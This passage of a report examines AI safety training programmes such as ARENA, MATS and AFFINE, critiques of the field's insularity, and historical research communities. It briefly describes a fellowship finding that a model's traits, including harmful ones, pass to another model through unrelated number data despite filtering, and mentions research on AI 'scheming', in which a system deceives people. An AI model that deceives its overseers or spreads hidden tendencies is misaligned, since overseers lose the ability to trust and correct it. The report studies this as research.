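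On a scale of 1 to 10, the students rated their skill in interpretability at 3.7 before the course and 6.4 after it. Their ratings rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. On average, they guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. One student thought speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. These are all self-assessments. ARENA could run a stricter test by setting the same coding tasks at the start and end of the course and checking whether the students' programs work.

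ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workplace for people in the field. Students rated being there 9.4 out of 10, higher than their enjoyment of the course (8.8), and repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. Watson said something similar about breakfast at Cold Spring Harbor. But ARENA's students stayed 40 minutes away, and several thought living closer would have brought the group together.

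Iliad offers a course with more mathematics and less coding, for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The course usually lasts four weeks and runs from ten to six on weekdays, with a different topic each day. The April 2026 course was at LISA. In August Iliad ran a three-week version at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, straight after its annual conference there. Iliad's *Announcing* describes the autumn programmes and how Iliad chooses applicants, which is by "estimated mathematical strength". This criterion recalls Delbrück's admission test. Students who do very well may move on to a mentored fellowship, according to Iliad's *Announcement*.

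Iliad has published the April course's lecture notes and exercises, which about 20 people helped to write. They are starting to serve as a textbook. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto for 2026–27, lists them first among its suggested readings. In Kuhn's account, once researchers have stopped arguing about first principles, they can leave them to textbooks. Alignment researchers are still arguing about first principles, so students who learn from one set of notes may mistake its authors' choice of topics for the field's settled view.

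### Mentored research fellowships

MATS began as a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the programme, of $250,000, in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer. Each fellow works full-time on a research project for ten to twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

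MATS fellows in the autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December, received $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. MATS reports that most fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Each additional fellow costs MATS $40,800, about six times what Russell Sage budgeted for each participant in its 2026 institute, though the fellowship is several times longer.

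Mentors strongly influence what fellows work on. One large group of mentors includes researchers from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI and from Redwood Research, a non-profit. At the start of the programme, dozens of researchers present projects they would like done. Fellows can propose their own, but mostly they try out the mentors' ideas for about a week and rank them. From the second week each fellow has a project, and the person who proposed it normally becomes the main mentor. Other mentors decide less in advance. In a theoretical stream about when people can justifiably trust AI systems, for example, the mentor and fellows agree on a topic together by the second week.

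The AI companies' own fellowships work in a similar way. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. They choose from projects that the company's researchers pitch, spend four months on experimental questions that fit its priorities, and aim to publish the results. In one project, fellows took a model with a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the numbers had nothing to do with them. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. The finding matters for safety because harmful tendencies spread in the same way, and filtering the data did not stop them.

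In September, OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship that runs for nearly five months. Fellows must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, without access to the company's internal systems. They can work alongside other fellows at Constellation, a shared workplace in Berkeley.

Getting into MATS has become very hard. According to an unsigned analysis of its admissions, about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 led to about 120 offers. A language model screened out the weakest applicants and scored the rest, although applicants generally may not use one to write their answers. For experimental research, research skill made up half of the total score, technical skill 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The research score counted in full if the applicant's past work directly matched the projects, but was multiplied by 0.85 for a looser match and by 0.6 for a distant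 one.

Suppose two applicants score 80 out of 100 on everything, but only the first has directly relevant experience. The first gets a total of 80. The second's research score falls to 48, so the total is 0.5 × 48 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64. The rule makes sense if fellows have to produce something in ten weeks, but it favours people who already work on the same things as the mentors. It would have lowered the scores of the physicists who took the phage course in 1947, and it fits poorly with MATS's stated aim of finding talent that other routes overlook.

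### What happens to the alumni

The programmes publish figures on what their participants do afterwards, but few of them explain how they collected the figures.

| Programme | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months | No method given |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 6 of 26 had full-time jobs in the field lined up | Survey of all finishers on the last day |
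| MATS | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security | No method given |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 65% published and over 35% joined Anthropic | No method given |

BlueDot's figure is hard to reconcile with its other claims. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, but BlueDot says that hundreds of its alumni now work to make AI go well, and that only a few thousand people do such work anywhere. It may define an "impactful role" broadly, or count only recent graduates. The six ARENA students with job offers all had them before the course began, so the course did not get them those jobs. Two other students were in hiring processes that came directly from being at LISA.

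An earlier survey shows how much the MATS figure could depend on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 72 alumni, or 46 per cent, answered a survey in 2024. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, including 29 per cent who did so independently. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from about 36 per cent, if nobody who ignored the survey was working on alignment, to about 90 per cent, if all of them were. The true figure was probably closer to the top of that range, because many people ignore surveys for no particular reason, but the survey alone cannot show this.

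Another 123 alumni answered a survey in 2025, though successful and engaged people were more likely to reply, according to the unsigned analysis. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, the most common answer, while 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore came from being easier to hire, which helps the individual but adds less to the field if someone equally good would otherwise have got the job. The employment figures are less reliable, because the table shows at least 83 per cent of respondents in every cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text gives a range that starts at 50 per cent.

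MATS is better placed than the earlier courses were to find out how much difference it makes. Its mentors rank their applicants, offer places to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. Applicants who only just got a place should be much like those who only just missed one, so MATS could compare the two groups' careers a few years later.

### The first AFFINE seminar

AFFINE advertised 30 free places at Hostačov, a country house near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. A private funder covered the costs, according to *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. So many people applied that AFFINE added an online version, with shared discussions but no mentored projects.

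AFFINE's organisers object that other programmes draw people who could have done foundational work away from the question of how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and towards easier problems, such as controlling weak or moderately capable systems. They argue that nobody has yet stated the central problem of alignment satisfactorily, because the concepts it depends on, such as mind and value, are unclear. Funders and employers nevertheless reward results that are easy to judge, and most programmes want them within months. AFFINE argues that in an unsettled field, the only predictable way to produce such results quickly is to accept someone's framing and work inside it.

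The organisers also expect progress in AI to make skill at framing problems more valuable. Models improve fastest at well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, including coding and technical mathematics. If AI companies hand alignment research over to their models, which the organisers expect to happen by default, the models will do best at questions that someone has already made precise. People will still have to find the right questions and understand the problems well enough to judge the answers.

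The phage group's experience supports part of this argument. Doermann could finish an experiment in one summer because others had already agreed on the viruses, bacteria and methods. But his result held up, so accepting a framing to get quick results is not always harmful. The harm depends on whether researchers can give up the framing later.

Coefficient Giving disagrees with AFFINE about what the field lacks. It wrote in its letter that in early 2025 better models were making safety experiments easier, and that the main bottlenecks were "no longer useful research paradigms" but money and talent. It raised its grants for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The two organisations partly mean different things by "paradigm". Coefficient means lines of work that can absorb many researchers and give results, and the fellowships' publications suggest that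 these exist. AFFINE is asking whether any of those results will still apply to a superintelligence. A count of publications cannot answer that, because researchers can solve many problems within a mistaken framework, as Ptolemy's astronomers did.

The seminar required no papers or projects. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge their output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. It worked better when the organisers said outright that participants were there to work on ambitious theory, not on experiments or anything they could make much progress on in a month.

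Nineteen mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, some for the whole month and others for part of it, but participants learned most from one another. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and anyone interested could arrange a session. The organisers think that teaching an idea makes people rethink it. According to Fleck, an idea also changes a little each time someone passes it on, which is useful in a seminar meant to produce new framings. The organisers came to regard standing at a whiteboard and thinking as the most valuable activity, and they plan to schedule less next time.

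Several participants wanted to work in government policy or public communication instead of research. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar but changed their minds, partly because these participants found the seminar much more useful than events about policy.

A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 and on their long-term productivity at 8, and were each still in touch with about seven others. The organisers rightly gave these numbers little weight. A high score for effect on understanding shows that people changed their minds, but not whether they now understand the problem better or whether they came away with thirty different views or one. Convergence on one view is a real concern because the seminar, though intended to avoid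 early framing, told participants from the start which kinds of work to leave aside. The organisers could have checked for this by asking everyone to write down the central problem before and after the seminar and comparing the answers.

AFFINE plans another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and a fellowship for longer work. It intends to begin the next seminar with the hard problems and the known weaknesses of existing models, and to give each participant a regular mentor.

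### Is the field too closed?

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors describe AI safety as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to overlapping circles interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly in moral decisions). They examined how its ideas spread through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. They see building the community and producing its research as reinforcing each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then write safety papers that circulate on the same forums.

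Their account helps explain how newcomers come to share a framing without anyone imposing it. But they did not study comparable groups in depth, including AI ethics researchers who focus on present-day harms. A similar study of those researchers, or of the phage group, might have found much the same pattern, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes that charge more directly. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends or partners. Most non-profits in the field, including MATS and ARENA, rely on a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and Macroscopic gave $30 million.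 Coefficient and Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, supplied about 96 per cent of MATS's cash donations that year. Coefficient also discloses in its letter that its chief executive's wife joined the MATS staff in December. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer.

One of Transformer's examples is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. Another example is research on "scheming", in which an AI system deceives people in pursuit of its own ends. Critics warned that most papers claiming to find scheming came from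 a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They compared this with 1970s research on teaching apes language, in which enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behaviour.

Later developments in interpretability are some evidence against lock-in. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from part of its work on mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads that work there and has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, told applicants for summer 2026 that simpler methods, such as reading and editing a model's written reasoning, were welcome if they suited the problem. A prominent mentor can therefore redirect many trainees within a year. They move quickly because they depend on the mentor's judgement, so a mistaken change of direction would spread just as fast.

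Defenders of the field reply that it built its own institutions because universities would not take the problem seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. Government research agencies have also shown little interest, and universities cannot afford to train the largest models. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

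This explains well how the separation began, but it justifies less of the separation now. Saphra describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and there are courses on it at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. The alignment community created some of the remaining barriers itself. To join the Alignment Forum, one of its main places for discussion, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places, and rejection by academics was not among them. They said that they didn't know how to write such papers, that they were too busy and nobody wanted to, or that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

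## What the successful communities had in common

ARENA gives its students exercises, MATS gives its fellows mentors, and AFFINE put thirty people in a country house. Each arrangement has a precedent in the five historical cases, but those cases had very different outcomes. The Dartmouth column below covers the summer of 1956 and American AI research over roughly the next decade.

| | Phage group | Copenhagen | Macy conferences | Dartmouth | Behavioural economics |
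|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time together | Three weeks, longer for some | Usually one to two years | About 21 days over seven years | Eight weeks for three people, less for the rest | Usually two weeks |
| Course | Yes, in the laboratory | No, joint research | No | No | Yes, lectures |
| Shared test object | Seven phages and one host strain | Atomic spectra | None | None | None, but standard theory was a common baseline |
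| Who could enter | Anyone interested who could do the mathematics | Young physicists with fellowships or an invitation | Invited, mostly established researchers | People McCarthy and his colleagues invited | Selected doctoral students and new faculty |
| Rival centre | Pasteur Institute | Zurich and others on the mathematics, almost none on interpretation | Bell Laboratories, on information | Neural-network groups | Gigerenzer's group in Berlin |
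| Main funders | Rockefeller Foundation, for Delbrück's early work | Danish state, Carlsberg, Rockefeller charity | Macy Foundation | Rockefeller Foundation, later ARPA | Sloan and Russell Sage |
| Shared methods | Yes | Yes | No, only some vocabulary | Not that summer, but symbolic methods later | Yes |
| Lasting discipline | Yes | Yes | Barely, under its own name | Yes | Yes |
| Correct theory | Largely, though not the one Delbrück hoped for | Yes for the mathematics, unsettled for the interpretation | No common theory | No, neural networks later overtook it | In part, with some effects overstated |

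### What the Macy conferences lacked

Total time spent together does not explain the difference. Someone who went to all ten Macy conferences on cybernetics spent about as many days there as a phage student did at Cold Spring Harbor, and about a week more than most students did at a behavioural economics summer institute. If total time were what mattered, cybernetics should have done at least as well as behavioural economics. The Macy days were spread over seven years, however, which must have made it harder to finish anything.

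Several other features don't distinguish the successful communities either, because the Macy group had them too. It had brilliant members, support from a patient private foundation, people from many disciplines, plenty of informal talk and a strong sense of founding something new. A science may need some of these, but a group can have all of them and still not agree.

In the successful communities, two people who disagreed could work through the same problem and find where their reasoning diverged. The Macy group had no way to do this. Phage workers could count the same plaques, and physicists could calculate the same spectrum. Behavioural economists had no organism or standard task in common, but they could all estimate how far people's choices departed from the standard theory. A shared test object is therefore one way to get this kind of check, but not the only one.

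The successful communities also took in people at the start of their careers, who had little to give up by learning a new method because they had not yet chosen one. In contrast, the core members of the Macy group already had laboratories, reputations and theories, and many Dartmouth participants had their own agendas. Newcomers did not have to be young, however. The 1947 phage class included established physicists who had come to learn a new field.

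A third difference is that in phage research and behavioural economics, a few people had agreed on a way of working before anyone taught a course. Delbrück's growth curve was six years old when the first students plotted one, and prospect theory was fifteen years old when the first summer institute opened. The courses mostly spread this agreement rather than creating it. Copenhagen is the exception, because its visitors helped work out the new methods.

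Rival centres existed in some form nearly everywhere, so they can't explain why some groups agreed and others did not. But they do seem to affect whether the agreement was right. Researchers in Paris corrected Caltech researchers on lysogeny, and scattered neural-network groups kept working on a method that most AI researchers had abandoned. By contrast, Bohm had few allies in disputing the orthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics, which went largely unchallenged for decades.

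This pattern rests on only five cases, which can show at most five of the 128 ways that seven features can be present or absent. We could trust it more if it also appeared in groups that other people chose for other reasons.

### Chemistry in Giessen and Glasgow

The best-known comparison is the historian Jack Morrell's 1972 article on two laboratories, Justus Liebig's at the small German university of Giessen and Thomas Thomson's in Glasgow. Both men taught practical chemistry in the first half of the nineteenth century and wanted their students to do research. Liebig's students took posts in universities and factories across Europe, while Thomson's school faded. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, credits Morrell's article with starting a line of historical work, partly because it compared a failure with a success.

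According to Servos, Morrell held that a research school depends on patrons, a steady supply of students, a way of reaching readers, a leader who can direct people towards productive questions, and problems that students can solve "in limited time by predictable methods". Giessen had its clearest advantage in the last of these. Liebig had improved combustion analysis, which measures the carbon in an organic compound by burning it. The chemist weighs a sample, burns it completely, and passes the gas through glass bulbs of potash, which absorbs the carbon dioxide. The bulbs' gain in weight is the weight of the carbon dioxide, and 12/44 of that is carbon.

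If a student burns 0.400 grams of a sugar and the bulbs gain 0.586 grams of carbon dioxide, the sample held 0.586 × 12/44, or 0.160 grams of carbon, which is 40 per cent. A second student who burns the same sugar should get the same answer, and if not, at least one of them has made a mistake. An ordinary student could learn to do this reliably and then apply it to many compounds, including many that nobody had analysed. Thomson's students mostly worked on minerals and atomic weights. Each mineral needed its own sequence of separations, and small errors mattered because Thomson was trying to show that atomic weights were whole multiples of that of hydrogen. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius harshly criticised the results.

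Liebig's potash bulbs, which chemists used to measure carbon content, did much the same for organic chemistry as plaque counts did for phage research. Chemists later reworked Liebig's ideas about how organic compounds are built, but they could still use a carbon content measured at Giessen.

Liebig's school had other advantages besides the bulbs. Liebig was 21 when he went to Giessen, while Thomson was 44 when he took up his Glasgow chair. Liebig also edited a journal and won growing support from the state. Servos stresses that Morrell refused to attribute the outcome to any single factor, and adds that what helps a school in one setting can hurt it in another. Teaching chemistry in a laboratory cannot have been decisive on its own either, because private schools of mining and pharmacy were doing it before Liebig, as Times Higher Education's *Prussian animated by English sewage* points out.

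Only about a fifth of Liebig's students worked on organic chemistry problems that he had suggested and directed. Many of the others went into industry or government, where they promoted his ideas. Among the early phage students, a similar share, one in four, joined the founder's line of research. Counting only these students would miss much of either school's influence.

In 1981 another historian, Gerald Geison, reviewed the studies of research schools published since Morrell's and listed fourteen features to look for. The Macy conferences clearly had six of them: charismatic leaders, leaders with a research reputation, an informal style, a new field, access to publication and enough money. They clearly lacked another six: a focused programme, simple techniques that people could quickly put to use, a pool of recruits, students who published early under their own names, a record of placing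 students in jobs, and a university base. Members could have disagreed about whether the conferences had the other two, the leader's institutional power and the group's cohesion.

That division matches the table well, but some items on the list are partly results of success. A school that is doing well can more easily place students in jobs and win a secure university base. The items a founder has to arrange at the start, such as the focused programme, the quick techniques and the recruits, are more informative.

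Servos suspects that skill at the bench was only a small part of what students learned in these places, and that masters mainly passed on a sense of which problems were worth attacking, along with the enthusiasm to keep going. If so, Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge applies to choosing problems as well as to technique, and students cannot check their choice of problems against a standard answer. August Kekulé, who did much to found the theory of molecular structure, later advised, "Free yourselves from the spirit of the school". He had turned down an assistantship with Liebig and gone on to learn from three other chemists.

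### From a loose network to a specialty

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, took the phage group as his main case and traced four kinds of tie between its members: serious discussion of current work, joint papers, teaching, and work in the same laboratory. As these ties multiply, a field passes through four stages, which Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out in detail:

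- In a paradigm group, at least two researchers have come to see a problem in the same new way, but they may not know each other.
- In a network, pairs and threes talk regularly, work together and begin to recruit.
- In a cluster, members know that they belong to a group and outsiders have a name for it. It usually has at least three researchers with doctorates, plus students, in one or a few institutions.
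- In a specialty, institutions train and hire people for posts that they define as belonging to the field.

Mullins thought most groups never reach the final stage. To reach it, a group needs a research programme, somewhere to train students, money, and an organiser, who need not be the person with the ideas. The Macy group had money, an able organiser in Fremont-Smith and, after 1949, a name, but it had no research programme and no students. In Mullins's scheme, it looked like a cluster from the outside but could not train successors.

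By his count, more than 40 per cent of the phage group's members were physicists. Turnover was high, and most of the earliest members did not stay in phage work. At any one time the group consisted largely of pairs and threes. Recruitment peaked in the network stage, before much of a community had formed. Over the new science's first twenty years, most of the members changed, but the group kept the same seven phages, the plaque count and the course.

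Harvey objects that historians gave the phage group its name and membership only after they knew it had mattered. Mullins never settled who belonged, and he paid little attention to whether the group's ideas were any good. When he applied the four-stage scheme to American sociology, he had to force people into convenient camps, and Harvey judges his account of the Chicago sociologists seriously inaccurate. These criticisms damage the case for the four stages as a general law. They do less harm to the finding about turnover, because a historian inventing a tidy group would be unlikely to give it such an unstable membership.

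In the same year Mullins and Belver Griffith compared several such "coherent groups", including the phage workers. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, summarise the pair's claim that small, emotional and intensely interacting groups drive most scientific change, and that larger informal networks grow up around them. But a comparison that starts with groups that changed their fields can't show whether intensity set them apart from other groups. The Macy members also seem to have been intense, judging by Mead's broken tooth and Harrower's resignation.

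Hackett and colleagues describe a usual path in which researchers in several places work on similar problems without knowing it, discover each other through publications, and begin to talk. Agreement on problems, definitions and techniques comes late, emerging gradually from the debate. They also list other ways in which fields begin, including new instruments, new practical uses and the interest of powerful outsiders, so fields often begin with a close-knit group, but not always.

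Heinze, Heiberger and Riebling (2013) conclude that rapid growth in research need not lead to a new specialty or subdiscipline either. They traced citations to two breakthroughs that won Nobel Prizes, the scanning tunnelling microscope, which makes images of single atoms, and buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped molecule of carbon. Both led to a great deal of further research, but the networks that grew from them differed a lot in structure and cohesion. A tool that is useful in many fields may be absorbed by them, which is roughly what happened to feedback.

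### Island meetings and a synthesis centre

None of these studies isolates what people gain from staying in the same place. The sociologist John Parker has looked at this most closely. He spent fifteen years following the Resilience Alliance, a small group of ecologists and social scientists who studied how an ecosystem and the people who depend on it absorb a shock or tip into a different state, as when a clear lake turns permanently murky. The group's leader, the ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling, brought a theory of how groups interact and a set of practices for creative work, both of which he had developed in earlier collaborations (Parker 2025, *Case Study and Methods*). The group held its most important meetings on remote islands.

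In a 2012 article, *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements*, Parker and Edward Hackett argued that these short, isolated and intense meetings drove the group's best work. Members became fond of one another, tried out half-formed ideas without embarrassment, and went home with enough confidence to face colleagues who thought the theory was vague. Parker and Hackett also found that the closeness which helped members create the theory made outsiders more likely to doubt it, and made that doubt harder to deal with.

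Parker (2025) expanded the study into a book, *Island Time*, which draws on five sets of data collected over the years. In the *Introduction* (2025), Parker complains that earlier researchers, who mostly mapped networks of ties, could not see how a new idea arises when a few people talk. That is a fair criticism of Mullins, whose figures show who worked with whom but not what changed anyone's mind. Parker observed the group in person, but he also influenced it, because during the last meetings the leaders asked him for advice based on his research, and it shaped what they decided.

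Those meetings went badly. The group of friends was trying to become a formal organisation while keeping its old habits, and its members disagreed about where to go next. *Collapse* (Parker, 2025) describes the group as "stuck in a resilient yet undesirable state", the kind of trap described in the group's own theory. The group chose to disband and reorganise. The island setting was the same as before, so isolation and friendship were not enough to produce agreement once members wanted different things. Because this is only one group, we can't tell how much of its early success came from the islands and how much from Holling.

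The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis, which opened in California in 1995, has hosted many working groups of the same kind, so their results can be compared. It pays scientists from different institutions to come for several days at a time and combine data that others have collected. Between visits they work apart. *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (Hampton and Parker, 2011) analysed the groups' publications from ten years of research there. Groups that met more face to face produced more papers, and those that included a scientist resident at the centre produced more still. Groups that spanned more institutions also produced more, although working across many institutions usually lowers a team's output. People who took part collaborated more afterwards.

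This is better evidence for meeting in person than any single famous case, but a group whose project was going well had more reason to come back, so success may have led to some of the meetings. Hampton was also deputy director of the centre. Papers measure productivity, not agreement, and most of these scientists were already trained in ecology and its statistics. The groups met for a few days and then spent months apart, so the evidence supports the phage group's combination of summers and letters about as well as it supports a month in a shared house.

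### Neuroscience after 1962

Neuroscience is a useful check because it studies the brain, the subject on which the Macy group had failed to agree. In 1962 Francis Schmitt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Neurosciences Research Program to bring together people who studied the brain in different departments. It ran small meetings near Boston and then, in the summer of 1966, an Intensive Study Program of about four weeks in Boulder, Colorado. Leading researchers lectured on topics from molecules to behaviour, and the organisers turned the lectures into a thick book that served as a textbook for a field that had none. They held further programmes in 1969, 1972 and 1977.

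Neuroscience soon became a lasting discipline. Researchers founded the Society for Neuroscience in 1969, and about 1,400 people came to its first annual meeting in 1971. In its busiest years the meeting has drawn more than 30,000. Ralph Gerard, one of the society's main founders, had argued the analog side at the Macy conferences.

These people worked together without sharing a single theory. Schmitt, like many others in the early 1960s, hoped that molecules would turn out to store memories much as DNA stores heredity. Researchers found no such code, and most now think that memory depends largely on changes in the strength of connections between nerve cells. Neuroscience kept growing anyway, because its members could agree on how to record from a cell, stain a slice of tissue or measure a chemical without agreeing on how the brain thinks. Delbrück also failed to find the new physics he was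 looking for, and his field kept growing too.

The study programmes do not deserve all the credit. They taught by lecture and left the techniques to laboratories. The society grew out of a committee of the National Research Council, and in 1966, the year of the first programme, Harvard Medical School opened a department of neurobiology that brought together physiologists, biochemists and anatomists. More important, brain research had changed since the Macy conferences. When Gerard and McCulloch argued about what neurons do, hardly anyone could observe a single neuron at work. By the 1960s physiologists could place a fine electrode in or beside a single nerve cell and record its signals while an animal looked at a pattern.

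### Founders, money, timing and subject

The residential communities and courses may have made little difference. The sciences that succeeded may have done so because they had better people, more money, luckier timing or an easier subject.

Ability is the simplest of these to judge. Able founders are not enough, because a group that included von Neumann, Wiener and, as a guest, Shannon still failed, and Delbrück's ability did not turn *Phycomyces* research into a large field. They may still be necessary, since all five cases had them.

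Money did not distinguish the Macy group from the others either, since its foundation paid for seven years of meetings. Money matters more at a later stage, when a field needs posts and students. ARPA's support for symbolic AI is the clearest example. Jappe and Heinze (2016) found a similar pattern in how German and American universities responded to major breakthroughs. Universities with growing budgets and a high proportion of professors took up the new research early, while most of those with stagnant budgets and few professors took it up late. So money probably has a large effect on how fast a discipline spreads and where. The comparison is much weaker evidence about how the first few people come to agree, and it cannot rule out that donors backed groups that were about to succeed anyway.

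Timing is harder to dismiss. Schrödinger found his equation without Bohr's institute, several people found back-propagation independently, and economists became more open to psychology when their own programmes were in trouble. When several people independently reach a result within a few years, the field was probably ready for it. This is strong evidence against crediting any one community with a correct theory, but weaker evidence against crediting it with shared methods, since independent discoverers often leave behind notations and techniques that do not fit together until someone teaches a common version.

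The best evidence that format matters comes from comparing two events in AI, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and the RAND course two years later. Both dealt with the same subject, and Newell and Simon took part in both, but far more of the participants changed direction after the RAND course. Even this comparison is loose, because the RAND students had asked to learn simulation and their teachers had better programs to show than in 1956.

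The rival explanation that the five cases do least to rule out is that these communities succeeded because their subjects were tractable. Phages, spectra and choices between bets are all fairly easy to study and compare. But researchers partly choose how tractable their subject is. The Macy group stayed with the brain although von Neumann preferred viruses, whereas Delbrück chose about the simplest thing that copies itself. Neuroscientists kept the brain but broke it into pieces they could record from. In each of these successes, somebody set aside a larger question for a while to work on a smaller one whose answers others could check.

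A field with a tractable subject can reach agreement without a summer course. Eighteenth-century electricians did so through books, letters and experiments with the Leyden jar, without an institute or fellowships. By Kuhn's dating, they took up to four decades, whereas the physicists around Bohr settled their mathematics in about two years and phage workers built a common practice in about ten. Living and working together may explain some of that difference, though the electricians also had slower post, fewer colleagues and no salaries for research.

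## How early agreement can shut out better ideas

Fast agreement helps only if a community agrees on the right thing. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found in a computer simulation that researchers who share every result sometimes agree too soon.

### Zollman's model

Zollman adapted the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Suppose that some medical researchers have an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They work in rounds:

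1. Each researcher uses the treatment that they currently think is better.
2. Those who favour the new treatment try it several times and record the results. Those who use the old one learn nothing new, because they already know how well it works.
3. Everyone revises their confidence in the new treatment, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

The simulation stops when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better, or when everyone has gone back to the old one. In the second case they will never change their minds, because nobody is producing more evidence.

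For example, suppose the old treatment works half the time and the new one works 60 per cent of the time, but researchers know only that the new one's rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. One researcher tries the new treatment ten times, and it succeeds three times. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three successes and seven failures therefore multiply the odds by 1.5^(−4), which is about 0.20.

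A researcher who was 60 per cent confident started with odds of 1.5 to 1. The poor result lowers these to about 0.3 to 1, or 23 per cent, so this researcher stops testing. A researcher who was 90 per cent confident started with odds of 9 to 1. These fall to about 1.8 to 1, or 64 per cent, so this researcher continues. A treatment that works 60 per cent of the time will do this badly or worse in about one in eighteen batches of ten, so even a small field will see such a result before long.

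The effect of an unlucky result depends on who sees it. Suppose six researchers are each 60 per cent confident in the better treatment. One gets three successes in ten, and the other five each get five in ten, a result that leaves the odds unchanged. If everyone sees every result, the confidence of all six falls to 23 per cent and they give up the better treatment for good.

If the six are instead arranged in a ring, each hears only from the two on either side. The unlucky researcher and both neighbours stop testing, but the other three never hear the unlucky result and keep going. If everyone who tests the new treatment from then on gets the typical six successes in ten, each result multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. Each neighbour of the unlucky researcher hears one such result per round, so after two rounds both are back at 60 per cent and start testing again. One round later, their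 results bring the unlucky researcher back to 60 per cent too. The group keeps the better treatment, but it takes three rounds to get all six testing it again.

Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of several group sizes and three patterns of contact. The ring found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel, a ring with one member in contact with everybody. The group in which everyone heard from everyone found it least often but was by far the fastest. Zollman then tried every possible pattern of contact among three to six people. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks were so sparse that removing any link would have cut them in two, while the five fastest were missing at most three of the possible links. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, a densely connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to stop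 testing it altogether by the next round.

The ring works by giving the group transient diversity, a period in which a community keeps testing several approaches before it settles on one. Zollman later got the same benefit by giving researchers more extreme starting opinions, like those of the researcher at 90 per cent. But when he combined extreme opinions with sparse contact, the diversity never ended and the group failed to agree on the truth.

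### When the effect disappears

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With so small a difference, a batch of 1,000 trials of the new treatment will show a success rate below half about 46 per cent of the time, so misleading results are common.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other values. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also gained little accuracy from the ring. When 100 researchers all shared their results, they chose the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. A ring of 100 always chose it but took 1,977 rounds.

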